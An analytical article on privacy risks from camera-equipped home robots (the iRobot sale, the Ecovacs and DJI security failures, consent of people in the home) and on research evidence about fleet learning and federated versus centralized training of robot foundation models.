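Foreign ownership became an issue for Roomba owners in December 2025, when iRobot filed for bankruptcy protection. The buyer was Picea, the Chinese company that was already iRobot's main manufacturer and lender. On January 23, 2026, iRobot (2026) announced that Picea had acquired all of its equity. Fortune (2025) put iRobot's share of the US robot vacuum market at 42%.

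Years before this, Angle had promised that iRobot "does not – and will not – sell customers' personal information", as The Robot Report recalls. The takeover did not break that promise, because Picea bought the company and the data could stay where it was while control over it changed. A no-sale promise would have protected customers against data brokers but not against a change of ownership.

iRobot did set up a barrier. A separate American subsidiary, iRobot Safe, is responsible for protecting US customers' data. It has a board of US citizens, its own chief executive and a data security officer based in the United States. iRobot says that this structure and other controls keep its foreign owner apart from the data of customers in the US and elsewhere.

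This is more than most buyers of a bankrupt company's customer records would offer, and no misuse by Picea has come to light. But the strength of the barrier is unclear, because the announcement names no outside auditor and does not say who can dismiss the board or whether Picea's engineers may work on software that handles the data. Customers outside the United States have less assurance, because the subsidiary's stated responsibility is for American data and only unspecified "other controls" cover the rest.

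### People who never agreed

A home robot usually records people besides the one who accepted its terms. MIT Technology Review quotes Albert Fox Cahn, a privacy advocate who reviewed the Roomba testers' agreements, as objecting that they left one person to "unilaterally affirm the consent of every person within the home". The minor in the leaked picture was in no position to consent, and neither is a guest or a visiting nurse.

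A partner or housemate may be the hardest person to guard against. The Ecovacs intruders had to get past some security, even if it was poor, whereas a partner who set up the robot already has the password. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* promises that nobody can view the Romo's camera remotely without "your explicit consent", which the owner gives with a passcode or a code sent to a phone. This is a sensible defense against strangers, but it doesn't protect someone whose former partner still controls the account. An abuser could also use the robot to follow a person from room to room, which a fixed camera doesn't allow. The prominent robot cases all involve strangers, but security researchers and journalists would rarely hear about spying by a partner.

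A household that employs a nanny or cleaner can use its robot to monitor her, and she may lose the job if she objects. Video gathered in a warehouse to improve a robot's grip could also show who took a long break. US federal law puts few limits on silent video of people at work. Sound is more restricted, since about a dozen states require everyone in a private conversation to agree to its recording. European regulators doubt that employees can consent freely, because their employer has power over them. EU data protection law exempts purely household activities. This exemption may cover an owner who watches the robot's video at home, but not a company that trains a model on the same video.

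The leaks and intrusions are better documented than any case of an employer disciplining someone over a home robot's recordings. The risk of such discipline comes from ordinary features working as designed, so better security would not remove it.

### Live cameras and stored recordings

The cases so far only partly support the view, often held by people who favor federated learning for robots, that the central store of recordings is the main danger. The table shows how each case might have gone if the maker had kept no recordings or maps on its servers.

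| Case | What others could reach | Known result | Without central storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba test images, 2020 | Stored images | At least 15 images shared online | Labelers would have had nothing to share |
| Ecovacs intrusions, 2024 | Live camera, speaker and controls | Harassment in at least three homes | No difference |
| DJI Romo, 2026 | Live cameras and microphones; stored maps | No known misuse | Maps safer, cameras still exposed |
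| Nest doorbell, 2026 | Stored video | Evidence for a police investigation | No past video to retrieve |
| iRobot sale, 2026 | Customer data and the company itself | No known misuse | Less data to inherit |

With federated learning, a robot still has a camera, an app that lets its owner look through it and a connection for software updates. Its maker could train a shared model without collecting any images and still suffer an intrusion like the one at Ecovacs. If the maker also offers teleoperation, it needs a live video link for that. Federated learning would have only partly protected the Romo maps, because an intruder could have rebuilt them from the live video.

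Gong and colleagues classify a risk by the part of the system that introduces it, even if the damage appears elsewhere. In the Romo case, the fault was in DJI's cloud service, although the damage would have come through a camera in someone's home. A better training method would not have fixed it. Gong and colleagues also found that earlier reviews of robots running on foundation models covered security attacks much more than privacy, which may help explain why people so often confuse the two.

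Storage makes some harms much worse. An intruder who checked 7,000 live cameras for one minute each would need almost 117 hours. Searching labeled recordings from the same homes for every cot, or for every apartment that is empty on Tuesdays, could take seconds. Software could watch the live cameras too, but only from the moment the intruder got in, while an archive also includes earlier recordings. Swenson heard his intruder, but residents would hear nothing if someone copied an archive.

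A live connection, on the other hand, lets a stranger control the robot. The Ecovacs intruders could use robot vacuums to chase a pet and shout at a family. A stranger in control of a humanoid with hands could presumably unlock a door or turn on a stove, and deleting old video would not prevent that.

Central storage is therefore the main source of risk from contractors, police or a new owner, because they mostly seek or inherit data the company already has. The intrusions are better evidence for securing or cutting the robots' live connection than for limiting central storage. A new owner could also use that connection to change what the robots collect in future, so a sale could put privacy at risk even if the maker had stored no data.

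The Romo can delete its footage automatically every 14 days, which limits how much is stored but doesn't prevent live spying. DJI has also advertised a local mode, described as "coming soon", in which the robot uploads no video or map data. Taken literally, that would protect against both problems, but owners would no longer be able to view their homes remotely. Researchers at the Australian Centre for Robotics have gone further and built a camera that scrambles the picture before digitizing it, which leaves no clear image to steal, either live or from storage. NZCity reported in 2024 that a robot can still navigate by the scrambled images, but that the camera was not yet ready to be sold. Picking up a wineglass requires a robot to see much more than avoiding a chair does, so success at navigation doesn't show that the images would be adequate for harder tasks.

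## How much do robots improve from what deployed fleets record?

Robots can improve a good deal by learning from what their fleet records, at least on the jobs that researchers have tested. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots packing phones into boxes failed in 25 of 120 trials before they began learning from the fleet's attempts. After 96 robots had pooled a working day's recordings, the failures fell to two. But those robots all did the same job at one site, with staff on hand to put everything back. A robot in a kitchen would have to benefit from recordings made in other people's kitchens, and the best evidence on that comes from an experiment that varied the number of homes.

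### How an attempt becomes a training signal

A successful attempt is easy to use because the model can imitate it. A failed attempt may contain two minutes of good work and one bad grasp, and the label "failure" doesn't show which part was bad. A correction covers only the few seconds when a human operator was in control.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, handle all three with one method. They work at Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops robot foundation models, and π∗0.6 is one of its VLAs. The method trains a second network, called a value function, to estimate from the camera images how far the robot is from finishing. Each step costs one point and a failed ending costs a great many, so a value of −600 means roughly 600 steps to go. For a movement that takes *N* steps, the software calculates the "advantage":

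advantage = V(after) − V(before) − *N*.

Suppose a robot loading a dishwasher has an estimated 600 steps left. It puts a plate in the rack in 30 steps, and the estimate drops to 540. The advantage is 600 − 540 − 30 = 30, because the movement took 30 steps but reduced the estimate by 60. If the robot instead drops the plate during those 30 steps and the estimate rises to 700, the advantage is 600 − 700 − 30 = −130.

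During training, the software attaches the words "Advantage: positive" to movements that clear a threshold and "Advantage: negative" to the rest. When the robot is deployed, it always gets the positive label, which steers it toward the better movements. Failed attempts therefore help with training even though the robot isn't steered toward repeating them. The method counts every human correction as positive, although Amin and colleagues concede that even expert operators are inconsistent.

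*Learning from Fleet Experience* does without a value function. Its software, as described earlier, searches the fleet's successes for moments that resemble the last seconds before a failure. A matching clip can be up to twice as long as the failed one, since robots do the same thing at different speeds. Each match raises the weight *w* of the movements it covers:

new *w* = 0.88 × old *w* + overlap,

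where the overlap runs from 0 (no match) to 1 (a complete match). The software picks training examples in proportion to their weights. A new recording starts at 0.5, so a complete match lifts it to 1.44, while an unmatched recording sinks to 0.44. The model then trains on the matched movements about three times as often, until that kind of failure becomes rare and the weight fades.

The improvement depended on this selection. With 16 robots packing phones, the full method raised the success rate from 79.2% to 86.7%. When the researchers turned off the matching and trained on all the successes equally, the rate fell from 79.2% to 64.2%.

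Wang and colleagues found something similar with their value estimates. Their software normally predicts a spread of possible outcomes for each situation, which preserves rare successes. When they replaced the spread with a single number and changed nothing else, the average score after live learning fell from 0.95 to 0.88. How much a fleet's recordings help therefore depends heavily on how the maker uses them.

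### What the fleets gained

Wang and colleagues started with a model trained on 337 hours of human demonstrations, which scored an average of 0.76 across eight tasks. They then trained on a larger collection of 652.5 hours, which added attempts by earlier versions of the model and "play" sessions in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. This raised the score to 0.88. The 16 robots then worked and learned for four hours, producing about 60 robot-hours of new recordings, and the score reached 0.95.

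The last step, which added seven points from about 9% more data, is the best measure of what the live fleet contributed. Two rival methods, one of them adapted from the π∗0.6 method, had at least as much fresh robot time and each reached 0.85.

These scores combine success rates with partial credit, though they are often quoted as success rates alone. The four shop tasks, such as restocking a freezer, were pass or fail. For the four long tasks, such as making tea or a cocktail, human graders gave partial credit for each step, so a robot that completed six of seven steps and then spilled the tea would score 0.86. The long tasks also had the most room to improve, and their scores rose from 0.68 to 0.79 and then 0.91.

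Amin and colleagues report that robots became faster and more reliable after training on their own attempts and on corrections. Successful jobs per hour more than doubled for mixed laundry and for espresso, and failures roughly halved. For T-shirts and shorts, a fleet of just four robots raised its output by half after two rounds of 300 attempts, with no human corrections. In the harder task of assembling boxes, output dropped after the first round and doubled only after the second.

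They also tried to remove one fault, a habit of folding T-shirts with the collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 attempts raised success to 97%. A maker that already knows about a fault may therefore be able to fix it with a few robots on its own premises.

Both fleets in these experiments learned jobs that engineers had chosen in advance, and π∗0.6 needed separate tuning for each job. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general successor. According to Physical Intelligence, this one model matches the speed and robustness of the separately tuned versions of π∗0.6. Its training data include episodes in which robots worked by themselves, but also data from people and from many kinds of robot, so the result doesn't show how much the robots' own episodes contributed.

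In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the robots' own attempts improved the model less than corrections from human operators did. Averaged over five tasks, a model trained only on demonstrations succeeded 36.3% of the time. Adding the corrections raised this to 81.0%, and adding the fleet's own experience raised it to 97.3%, which was better than human teleoperators managed on the same tasks. A maker that kept only the corrections would have had most of the gain in success, but about seven times as many failures as with the final model.

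### Do more robots keep helping?

The same researchers repeated their experiment with fleets of different sizes. The table's starting point is the model after human corrections, and each success rate comes from 120 trials.

| Task | Starting point | Smallest fleet | Largest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | 96.7% (4 robots) | 99.2% (16 robots) |
| Folding clothes | 85.8% | 83.3% (4 robots) | 98.3% (16 robots) |
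| Charging a phone | 60.0% | 40.0% (2 robots) | 97.5% (16 robots) |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | 75.0% (8 robots) | 93.3% (32 robots) |
| Packing a phone | 79.2% | 50.8% (4 robots) | 98.3% (96 robots) |

The smallest fleet ended up below the starting point on every task. The drops on the flower and clothes tasks amount to two or three trials and could be chance, but the drops on the two phone tasks are too large to be chance. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that a small fleet may not record enough varied successes to match its failures. A maker with only a handful of robots in use could get worse results from this method than from collecting no data.

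Phone packing has the longest curve. With 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 96 robots, the failures in 120 trials were 59, 35, 16, 9, 6 and 2. The success rate flattens after about 32 robots, as going from 32 to 64 prevented only three failures, compared with 19 when going from 8 to 16. Even so, each doubling up to 64 robots removed between a third and just over half of the remaining failures. The final drop, from six failures to two, is small enough that the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

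The failure count is probably the better guide for a home. A robot that did 20 such jobs a day would fail about once a day at 95% success and about once every three days at 98.3%, a difference an owner would notice.

It is less clear why the larger fleets did better. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so the 96-robot fleet had both more machines and more total hours. To separate the two effects, a study would have to compare 96 robots working for one day with eight robots working for twelve days.

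Variety between machines seems to matter. When the researchers trained on human corrections from a single robot, success at stool assembly fell from 63.3% to 1.7%, perhaps because the model had adapted to one workstation and one operator's habits. But the variety was still modest. All the robots were AGIBOT G2s, and those folding clothes worked with shirts in three colors. Much of the data from the extra phone-packing robots must have been repetitive.

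### Do more homes keep helping?

*π0.5* (2025) describes an experiment that separates the variety of locations from the quantity of data. Physical Intelligence recorded about 400 hours of housework by wheeled robots with two arms in about 100 homes. It trained versions of the π0.5 model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version trained on the same number of distinct examples, so any difference between them had to come from the range of locations.

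The researchers tested each version in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, packed things into a drawer, put away laundry and made a bed. Average performance generally rose with the number of training locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a comparison model trained on recordings from the test rooms.

On these four chores, recordings of the actual rooms gave little advantage over recordings of a hundred other places. This matters for privacy because makers often suggest that a robot has to learn from an owner's home to work well there. The chores are simple, and a robot might still need to learn where a family keeps its good glasses, but it could store that fact in its own memory.

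New homes may still help beyond about 100, because both models had room to improve. In a second test, the robots had to pick out objects that a person named. Performance rose steadily up to 104 locations, though more slowly for kinds of objects that were absent from the training data. Each new home brings new belongings, so the experiment doesn't show where this improvement levels off.

The model also depended on data from other sources. Another version, trained on the same 104 locations but without the company's other data, did much worse. That data included laboratory recordings, recordings from fixed robot arms in other homes, and captioned images from the web. A version trained on the test rooms without the other data also did much worse. Leaving out either the laboratory recordings or the fixed-arm recordings caused a marked drop in performance.

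Physical Intelligence also tried π0.5 in three real homes not used for training, with ten trials of each task, and reports that the robot succeeded consistently. The score gave credit for partial progress, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. The company collected its home recordings itself instead of getting them from customers' robots, and added public datasets of robot recordings and web images. A maker can evidently collect recordings in a hundred homes without recording its customers, for instance by paying for access.

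The case for a larger fleet is stronger for rare events. Wang and colleagues argue that deployed robots run into unusual failures that a fixed set of demonstrations misses. If a type of jam happens once in 10,000 dishwasher loads, it would occur about once every 100 days across 100 homes that each run one load a day, and about once a day across 10,000 homes. That is a good reason to collect data on unusual failures from many homes, along with enough successes to learn from, but not on every ordinary load.

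### From workstations to customers' homes

None of these experiments measured how much customers' home robots improve from one another's recordings. The 96 robots worked at a single collection site. Wang and colleagues varied the shelves, products and store layouts in their shop tasks, but they don't describe any private homes. Amin and colleagues ran π∗0.6 for more than two hours in a home that was new to it, where it folded unfamiliar laundry without interruption. The result is encouraging, but the run tested a trained model and did not show that recordings from homes had improved it. AGIBOT makes the robots in both fleets, and its employees co-wrote both fleet studies.

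The two test robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* had supplied no training data, but they were the same model as the others and did the same job, with slight differences in hardware and calibration, so the tests were less demanding than they may sound.

Physical Intelligence quotes a partner whose robots fold laundry for customers in laundromats and homes. The partner reports better folds, less time per garment and fewer interventions by its remote specialists since the two companies began working together. This is the closest of these accounts to ordinary commercial use, but the partner gives no figures and doesn't say whether the improvement came from customers' recordings or from a better model.

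Human labor is another obstacle. The 96-robot run produced 9,834 episodes, about 102 per robot, and each episode needed an operator to judge the outcome and reset the scene. The fleet stopped for an hour when the operators went to lunch. Amin and colleagues also list human labels, corrections and resets among the limits of their system. Owners will not reset a task, such as by emptying a dishwasher, so that a robot can try again. They would also judge its work less strictly than the testers, who failed a phone-packing robot for making no progress for more than eight seconds.

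Home data would also come from many more places, with fewer attempts from each per day. A robot that loads one dishwasher a day needs more than three months to record 102 attempts. Ten thousand such robots could match the research fleet's total in a day, with one attempt from each kitchen. Their data would be much more varied, and perhaps more useful, but harder to search. The matching software found the same folding step on shirts of different colors. Kitchens differ far more than those shirts did, and the experiments did not test whether the software could match a fumbled wineglass in one kitchen with a wineglass put down safely in another.

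Trial and error is also riskier around a family, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their training method takes no explicit account of safety.

The 96 robots shared a dedicated line to the cloud that carried 30 gigabits a second, which no household has, but a robot in a home would probably need much less. At 100 megabits a second, a phone-packing episode of 1.58 gigabytes would take about two minutes to upload, and the robots finished one about every four minutes.

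Ordinary compression could probably shrink the 1.58-gigabyte episode file considerably. Each time the robot requested movements from the cloud model, it sent three images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 0.45 megabytes uncompressed. An episode has about 3,500 time steps, which at that rate comes to almost exactly 1.58 gigabytes, so the training record seems to consist almost entirely of these uncompressed images. The wrist cameras capture 1,056 by 1,280 pixels, so the robots reached 98.3% success with far less detail than their cameras could supply. A person could still recognize a room, and possibly a face, in the smaller images.

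Using a cloud model for every movement is harder over a home connection. In the research fleet, 83% of the operations that returned movements to the robots took between 200 and 250 milliseconds, including any wait for the computation. An unreliable home connection would cause longer pauses, which is a practical reason to run the model on the robot.

The experiments also don't show that training needs a live stream of recordings. In Wang and colleagues' system, a typical episode was available for training 41 seconds after a robot produced it, but Amin and colleagues collected attempts in batches and retrained between batches. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, updating the robots' model five times as often lowered success from 86.7% to 75.0%. A home robot could probably hold its recordings for a day without much harm to the shared model, and the owner would have time to delete some.

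It is less clear how long a maker needs to keep recordings. *Learning from Fleet Experience* trained on a moving window of recent successes, about 100 phone-packing episodes for each training process. It used failures only as temporary search queries, although the system also saved episodes to disk. Wang and colleagues drew about half of each training batch from their older collection. Their model had to retain eight skills at once, while the phone-packing robots needed only one, so the maker of a general household robot may need to keep recordings longer.

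Both studies pooled their fleets' raw recordings on servers, and neither tested keeping the recordings on the robots. Their results are good evidence that a fleet's experience is valuable, but they don't show whether a maker has to gather that experience in one place. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model with federated learning and compare the results.

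## Can federated learning match training on pooled data?

In simulation, federated learning has matched centralized training when the clients started from a model that already had extensive robot training. It did much worse on physical arms at separate sites. Only one research group seems to have tried separate sites, using at most three, and none of the comparisons took place in homes.

The same group, Duan, Xie and colleagues, ran the most informative simulations. *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning* (2026) introduced DECENT-VLA, software for running such comparisons under fixed conditions. The group used it for fine-tuning, in which an existing model trains further on recordings of particular jobs, much as a maker would train one on recordings from customers' homes.

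### How the averaging works

Federated learning proceeds in rounds:

1. The server sends every client the current shared model.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own recordings, for 250 steps in this study.
3. The client sends back its model update and the number of examples it holds.
4. The server combines the updates into a new shared model, and the next round begins.

The standard way to combine them is a weighted average, known as federated averaging or FedAvg:

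θ = Σ (nₖ/N) θₖ.

Here θₖ is client *k*'s parameters after local training, nₖ is its number of examples, and N is the total number of examples across all clients. Suppose three homes hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and local training leaves one parameter at 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, respectively. The new shared value is 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8.

If each client took only one step of plain gradient descent per round, using all its data, the result would be identical to a step on pooled data. Such a step moves a client from θ to θ − ηgₖ, where gₖ is the average gradient over its examples (the direction in which the error grows fastest) and η is the step size. The weighted average of the clients' models is then

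θ − η Σ (nₖ/N) gₖ,

and that sum is simply the average gradient over everyone's examples.

But the clients would then have to exchange models after every step. A full update for π0.5, the Physical Intelligence model, is 7.24 gigabytes, so each client would have to upload 181 terabytes over 25,000 steps. If the clients exchanged models every 250 steps instead, each would make 100 uploads, totaling 724 gigabytes. However, during those 250 steps, each client's model moves toward whatever fits its own data. Engineers call this client drift, and averaging the drifted models may produce one that doesn't fit any client's data well.

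### Two arms that disagree about zero

Duan and colleagues' physical robots show how this can happen. Every site used the same model of arm, the cheap, open-source SO-101, but the wrist-roll angles recorded at two of the sites were 101.8 degrees apart, on opposite sides of zero and with no overlap. An arm's angles are measured from a zero point that depends on its calibration, so two arms in the same pose can give different readings.

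Suppose the right pose for gripping a cube reads +51 degrees on arm A and −51 degrees on arm B. If the model were a single number, client A would train it to +51 and client B to −51. With equal amounts of data, the average would be 0, which is 51 degrees wrong for both arms.

Pooling the recordings would not help such a simple model, because its best compromise is still 0. But a real model also receives camera images, so it can learn to output +51 in A's room and −51 in B's. A slightly larger toy model can do this too if its output is *a* × *s* + *b*, where *s* is +1 in A's room and −1 in B's. Centralized training finds *a* = 51 and *b* = 0, which is correct for both arms.

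In federated training, client A's data contain only *s* = +1, so they can't determine how much of the angle should come from *a* and how much from *b*. Starting from zero, gradient descent splits the angle evenly and reaches *a* = 25.5 and *b* = 25.5. Client B reaches *a* = 25.5 and *b* = −25.5. Averaging the two gives *a* = 25.5 and *b* = 0, which moves each arm halfway to the correct angle. The next round raises *a* to 38.25, and the error keeps halving each round.

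Averaging therefore reaches the solution in this toy model, but slowly. A VLA has billions of interacting parameters, and there is no guarantee that its errors will shrink as steadily.

### Eight clients in simulation

Duan and colleagues ran their simulations on LIBERO, a standard set of 40 tasks for a virtual robot arm, such as putting an object in a container. They gave each of eight clients the demonstrations for five tasks, so no client had examples of the other 35. They tested the shared model on all 40 tasks, ten times each.

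| Model | Parameters | Earlier robot training | Centralized | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 3.2 billion | Over 10,000 hours | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.1 billion | Thousands of hours, including simulation and human video | 96.75% | 91.0% |
| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | About 100 hours | 90.0% | 75.25% |

Duan and colleagues attribute these differences to pretraining, the training each model had before the experiment. A model pretrained on thousands of hours of data needs only small changes to learn the new tasks, so its eight copies stay similar and their average still works. SmolVLA has to change much more, so its copies end up further apart. This is plausible, but SmolVLA is also about a seventh the size of the others, so the experiment can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of size. GR00T is about as large as π0.5 and still lost 5.75 points, mostly on the longest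 tasks.

The tie for π0.5 is weaker evidence than it looks. Each federated score is the best of all the rounds the researchers evaluated, which favors federated learning because the scores are noisy. For the centralized π0.5, they used a publicly released model instead of training one for this comparison. The half-point difference is two trials in 400. Federated training evidently came close to a good centralized model, but the result doesn't show that it was better.

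Federated learning had a clearer advantage when objects swapped places. In that test, the federated π0.5 succeeded 43.25% of the time and the centralized one 22.5%. For GR00T the figures were 8.75% and 2.0%, while SmolVLA almost always failed either way. Duan and colleagues suggest that averaging discourages memorization. Each client can memorize object positions only for its own five tasks, and averaging tends to cancel whatever the eight copies of the model don't have in common.

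That would be useful in a kitchen, where people often move things. However, some of π0.5's advantage may come from how the public model's developers trained it. The federated version also did slightly worse when objects changed appearance (83.5% against 87.5%), and both versions nearly always failed when the goal of the task changed.

Two well-known alternatives to plain averaging did not help. FedProx, which penalizes clients for moving far from the shared model, scored 94.25% with π0.5, and FedAdam, which adapts the size of the server's steps, scored 96.25%. Duan and colleagues conclude that the choice of parameters to share matters more than how the server combines them. But they compared the methods only on π0.5, which had almost no room to improve, so a weaker model could still gain from a better method.

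### Sharing only part of the model

LoRA makes updates much smaller. To change a table of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters, it trains two thin tables, 1,000 by 64 and 64 by 1,000, whose product is the change. Together they contain 128,000 numbers instead of a million. For π0.5, LoRA cut each update from 7.24 gigabytes to 0.24, a thirtyfold reduction that would matter on a home internet connection, and the success rate was still 97.5%.

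LoRA lowered the other models' scores more. GR00T fell from 91.0% with full training to 87.0%, and SmolVLA from 75.25% to 55.25%, probably because LoRA's low-rank matrices cannot express changes as large as those models need. LoRA also learned more slowly, running about 20 rounds behind full training for π0.5 and about 100 rounds behind for SmolVLA.

Averaging also works less well with LoRA, as *Co-VLA* (Li, Er and colleagues, 2026) explains. The server usually averages the two thin tables separately, but the product of two averages is not the average of the products. Suppose each table holds a single number. One client has 2 and 3, which multiply to give a change of 6, and another has −2 and −3, which also give 6. The separate averages are 0 and 0, so the server makes no change, although both clients computed a change of 6. Clients start each round from the same tables, so real errors are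 less extreme.

Li and colleagues reduce the problem by pressing the clients to agree during training. Each client minimizes its own error plus a penalty:

(ρ/2) ‖θₖ − θ + uₖ‖².

The number ρ sets the strength of the penalty, and uₖ adds up the client's past differences from the shared model so that the next round can counteract them. FedProx has a similar penalty but doesn't keep this running total. SmolVLA trained with LoRA succeeded in 64.75% of trials across the four groups of LIBERO tasks with plain averaging, 73.5% with Li and colleagues' method and 74.25% with centralized training. The way a server combines updates can therefore make a large difference to a weaker model's success rate.

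Another option is personalization, in which clients share only part of the model. When Duan and colleagues let each SmolVLA client keep its own action head, the part that produces movements, success rose from 75.25% to 85.75%, with each client tested on its own five tasks. Personalization did not improve the two larger models.

It also left no usable shared model. The part on the server scored 0% on its own in every version the researchers tested, because it had only trained alongside the clients' private parts. A new robot would need a private part before it could do anything. The maker could supply one trained in its own test homes, but the researchers did not test this.

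### Real arms at two and three sites

In their physical experiments, Duan and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 to stack colored cubes. Each of the six tasks specified which color to put on which, and had 50 human demonstrations recorded at a single site. With two sites, each client trained on three tasks, and with three sites, each trained on the two stacking orders for one pair of colors. The researchers then tested all six tasks at every site.

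The model trained on pooled recordings did better in both experiments. With two sites, it succeeded in 70.8% of 120 trials, against 55.0% for the federated model. With three sites, the success rates were 67.8% and 43.3% over 180 trials. These gaps, of 15.8 and 24.5 points, are too large to attribute to chance differences between trials. But each experiment compared only one model of each kind, so another training run might give a somewhat different gap. The two experiments also divided the tasks differently, so they don't show that adding sites makes federated learning worse.

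The robot trained with federated learning usually reached for the correct cube but then gripped it badly or placed it imprecisely. It had apparently learned what to do but lost accuracy in its movements, as you would expect if averaging had blurred the sites' different joint angles.

The researchers also tested the three-site models in a simulation matched to one site, using the same 258 cube layouts for both models. The centralized model completed the stack in 13.6% of trials and the federated one in 7.8%. Moving the cubes by up to five centimeters never reversed this ranking. The federated model did not show the advantage it had in LIBERO when objects swapped places.

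### Tests on a single arm

Other groups have reported better results on physical robots, but each used only one arm and divided its recordings among clients by task.

Miao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *FedVLA*, gave each of four clients one household task, such as opening a drawer or sorting pill bottles. Their model contains "experts", sections that specialize in different inputs, and the server gives more weight to clients that use similar experts. On a UR3 arm, this method succeeded 63.3% of the time, compared with 63.4% for centralized training and 53.3% for plain averaging. The individual task scores show that this method and centralized training tied, and that the 0.1-point difference comes from rounding. In simulation, the success rates were 63.3%, 65.0% and 51.7%, respectively. The clients shared only the middle of the model and kept their own input and output sections, so these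 results are for four partly personal models.

In *ROBOFL* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), federated learning beat centralized training on all six tasks tested with a Franka arm. Its average success rate was 59.17%, against 46.94% for a centralized model with LoRA. The server keeps each client's LoRA update as a separate expert and trains a router to choose among them. It then condenses the experts into one update and sends each client an equal blend of that update and the client's own expert. Each client sent and received about 312 megabytes in total per round.

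The server also trained on its own recordings from two of the six tasks, so this is not federated learning in the strictest sense. But those two tasks gained less than the average, so the server's recordings do not directly explain the advantage. A robot maker could use recordings from its own test homes in the same way. Zhang and colleagues say they did not give both approaches equal training budgets, so part of the gain may come from extra training. In simulation, their method scored slightly higher than the other approach on one set of 50 tasks (83.12% to 81.60%) but clearly lower on a set of eight (41.25% to 52.75%).

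Zhang and colleagues also ran their own adaptation of FedVLA on the Franka arm, where it scored 33.61%, about 13 points below centralized training. This result casts some doubt on whether FedVLA's earlier tie with centralized training would hold for other models and tasks, although researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own.

Li and colleagues tested SmolVLA on a single SO-101 arm with four clients, again one task each. Their method succeeded in 159 of 160 trials, centralized training in 155 and plain averaging in 142. The federated runs processed four times as many training examples as centralized training did, and the researchers moved the objects only a centimeter or two from their positions in the demonstrations. The method's four-trial lead over centralized training therefore means little, but plain averaging's shortfall is informative because it occurred despite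 the extra training.

| Study | Physical setup | Centralized | Plain averaging | Study's own federated method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | SO-101 arms, two sites | 70.8% | 55.0% | None |
| Duan and colleagues | SO-101 arms, three sites | 67.8% | 43.3% | None |
| Miao and colleagues | One UR3 arm | 63.4% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | One Franka arm | 46.9% | Not tested | 59.2% |
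| Li and colleagues | One SO-101 arm | 96.9% | 88.8% | 99.4% |

Plain averaging performed worse than centralized training in every physical test that included both. Each of the more elaborate methods matched or outperformed centralized training when its own developers tested it, but FedVLA did clearly worse when Zhang and colleagues tested it. Nobody seems to have tried any of these methods on robot arms at separate sites yet.

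### How different would homes be?

In most of these experiments, each client has different tasks. That is realistic for a group of factories but less so for homes, where many robots would do the same chores, such as loading dishwashers and folding laundry. Homes would differ more in their rooms, belongings and lighting than in their tasks.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ForgeVLA*, measured how much overlap between clients' tasks matters. They simulated ten clients on a group of ten LIBERO tasks. When each client had one task, the model produced by plain averaging succeeded 0.8% of the time. With three tasks per client it reached 17.6%, with five 75.6%, and with all ten 93.2%. Clients with more tasks also had richer data, so not all of the improvement came from overlap. Still, the results suggest that federated learning would work much better for a fleet doing the same chores in every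 home than for one in which every robot had a different job.

Robots often record images and movements without any description of the task. ForgeVLA addresses this by having each client run a classifier that picks the most likely instruction for a recording from a fixed list. The classifier was right 92.3% of the time when trained on a fifth of the available labeled data, and 76.7% of the time when trained on a single example per task. In a home, it could replace the outside workers who watch footage to describe it, at least for chores on the list.

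With three tasks per client, ForgeVLA nearly matched centralized training on one group of LIBERO tasks, scoring 98.6% against 98.8%. On another group it scored 55.2%, compared with 75.8% for centralized training and 28.8% for plain averaging. On the remaining two groups it trailed centralized training by 13 and 15 points. Zhou and colleagues also demonstrated the model on a physical arm but reported no success rates.

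They blame much of the loss on "feature collapse", in which the model's internal representations of different tasks become too similar to tell apart. ForgeVLA counters this by training clients to keep those representations separate. Zhou and colleagues argue that the collapse differs from client drift because it appears even when clients take a single local step per round. But in their experiments, a "step" is a full pass through the client's data, so ordinary drift could still occur.

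*FLAME* (Bou Betran, Longhini and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to imitating many different homes, with 400 simulated training environments for each of four tasks. Each environment was a client with 100 demonstrations and its own colors, textures, lighting and camera position. Because computing power was limited, only 20 random clients took part in each of 30 rounds. This resembles a home fleet, in which many robots would be offline or busy at any time. In most of the other studies, every client took part in every round.

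Models trained with plain averaging closed a box in 84% of trials in new environments and slid a block to a target in 24%. They never succeeded at scooping with a spatula or fitting a part onto a peg. Bou Betran and colleagues trained a small network from scratch and did not compare it with centralized training, so it is unclear whether federated learning caused the failures. In the block task, performance tended to rise with the number of clients, which is encouraging for large fleets. Performance was best at 25 passes through the local data per round and fell with more, perhaps because the models were fitting each client's environment too closely.

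A fleet may also include several kinds of robot. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Decoupled Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Embodied Intelligence in 6G*, simulated 16 clients with four types of arm and compared their model updates on a scale where 1 means identical directions. For the part of the model that controls movement, similarity was near zero between clients with different types of arm and about 0.6 between clients with the same type. For the language part, it was above 0.8 across all clients.

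They therefore averaged movement updates only among arms of the same type, vision updates among clients with similar surroundings, and language updates across all clients. The success rate was 84.8%, compared with 62.6% for plain averaging. Compression and less frequent sharing together reduced the average upload from 34 megabytes to about 1.5. The study didn't compare this method with training on pooled data. Grouping by type also wouldn't have separated Duan and colleagues' arms, which were all SO-101s.

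### Would better calibration close the gap?

Duan and colleagues think differences between the sites, especially in the arms' calibration and the operators' habits, likely caused the gap between federated and pooled training on real robots. With the same π0.5 model, the two methods had tied in simulation, where every client used an identical virtual arm. Most of the failures on the real robots were failures of precision.

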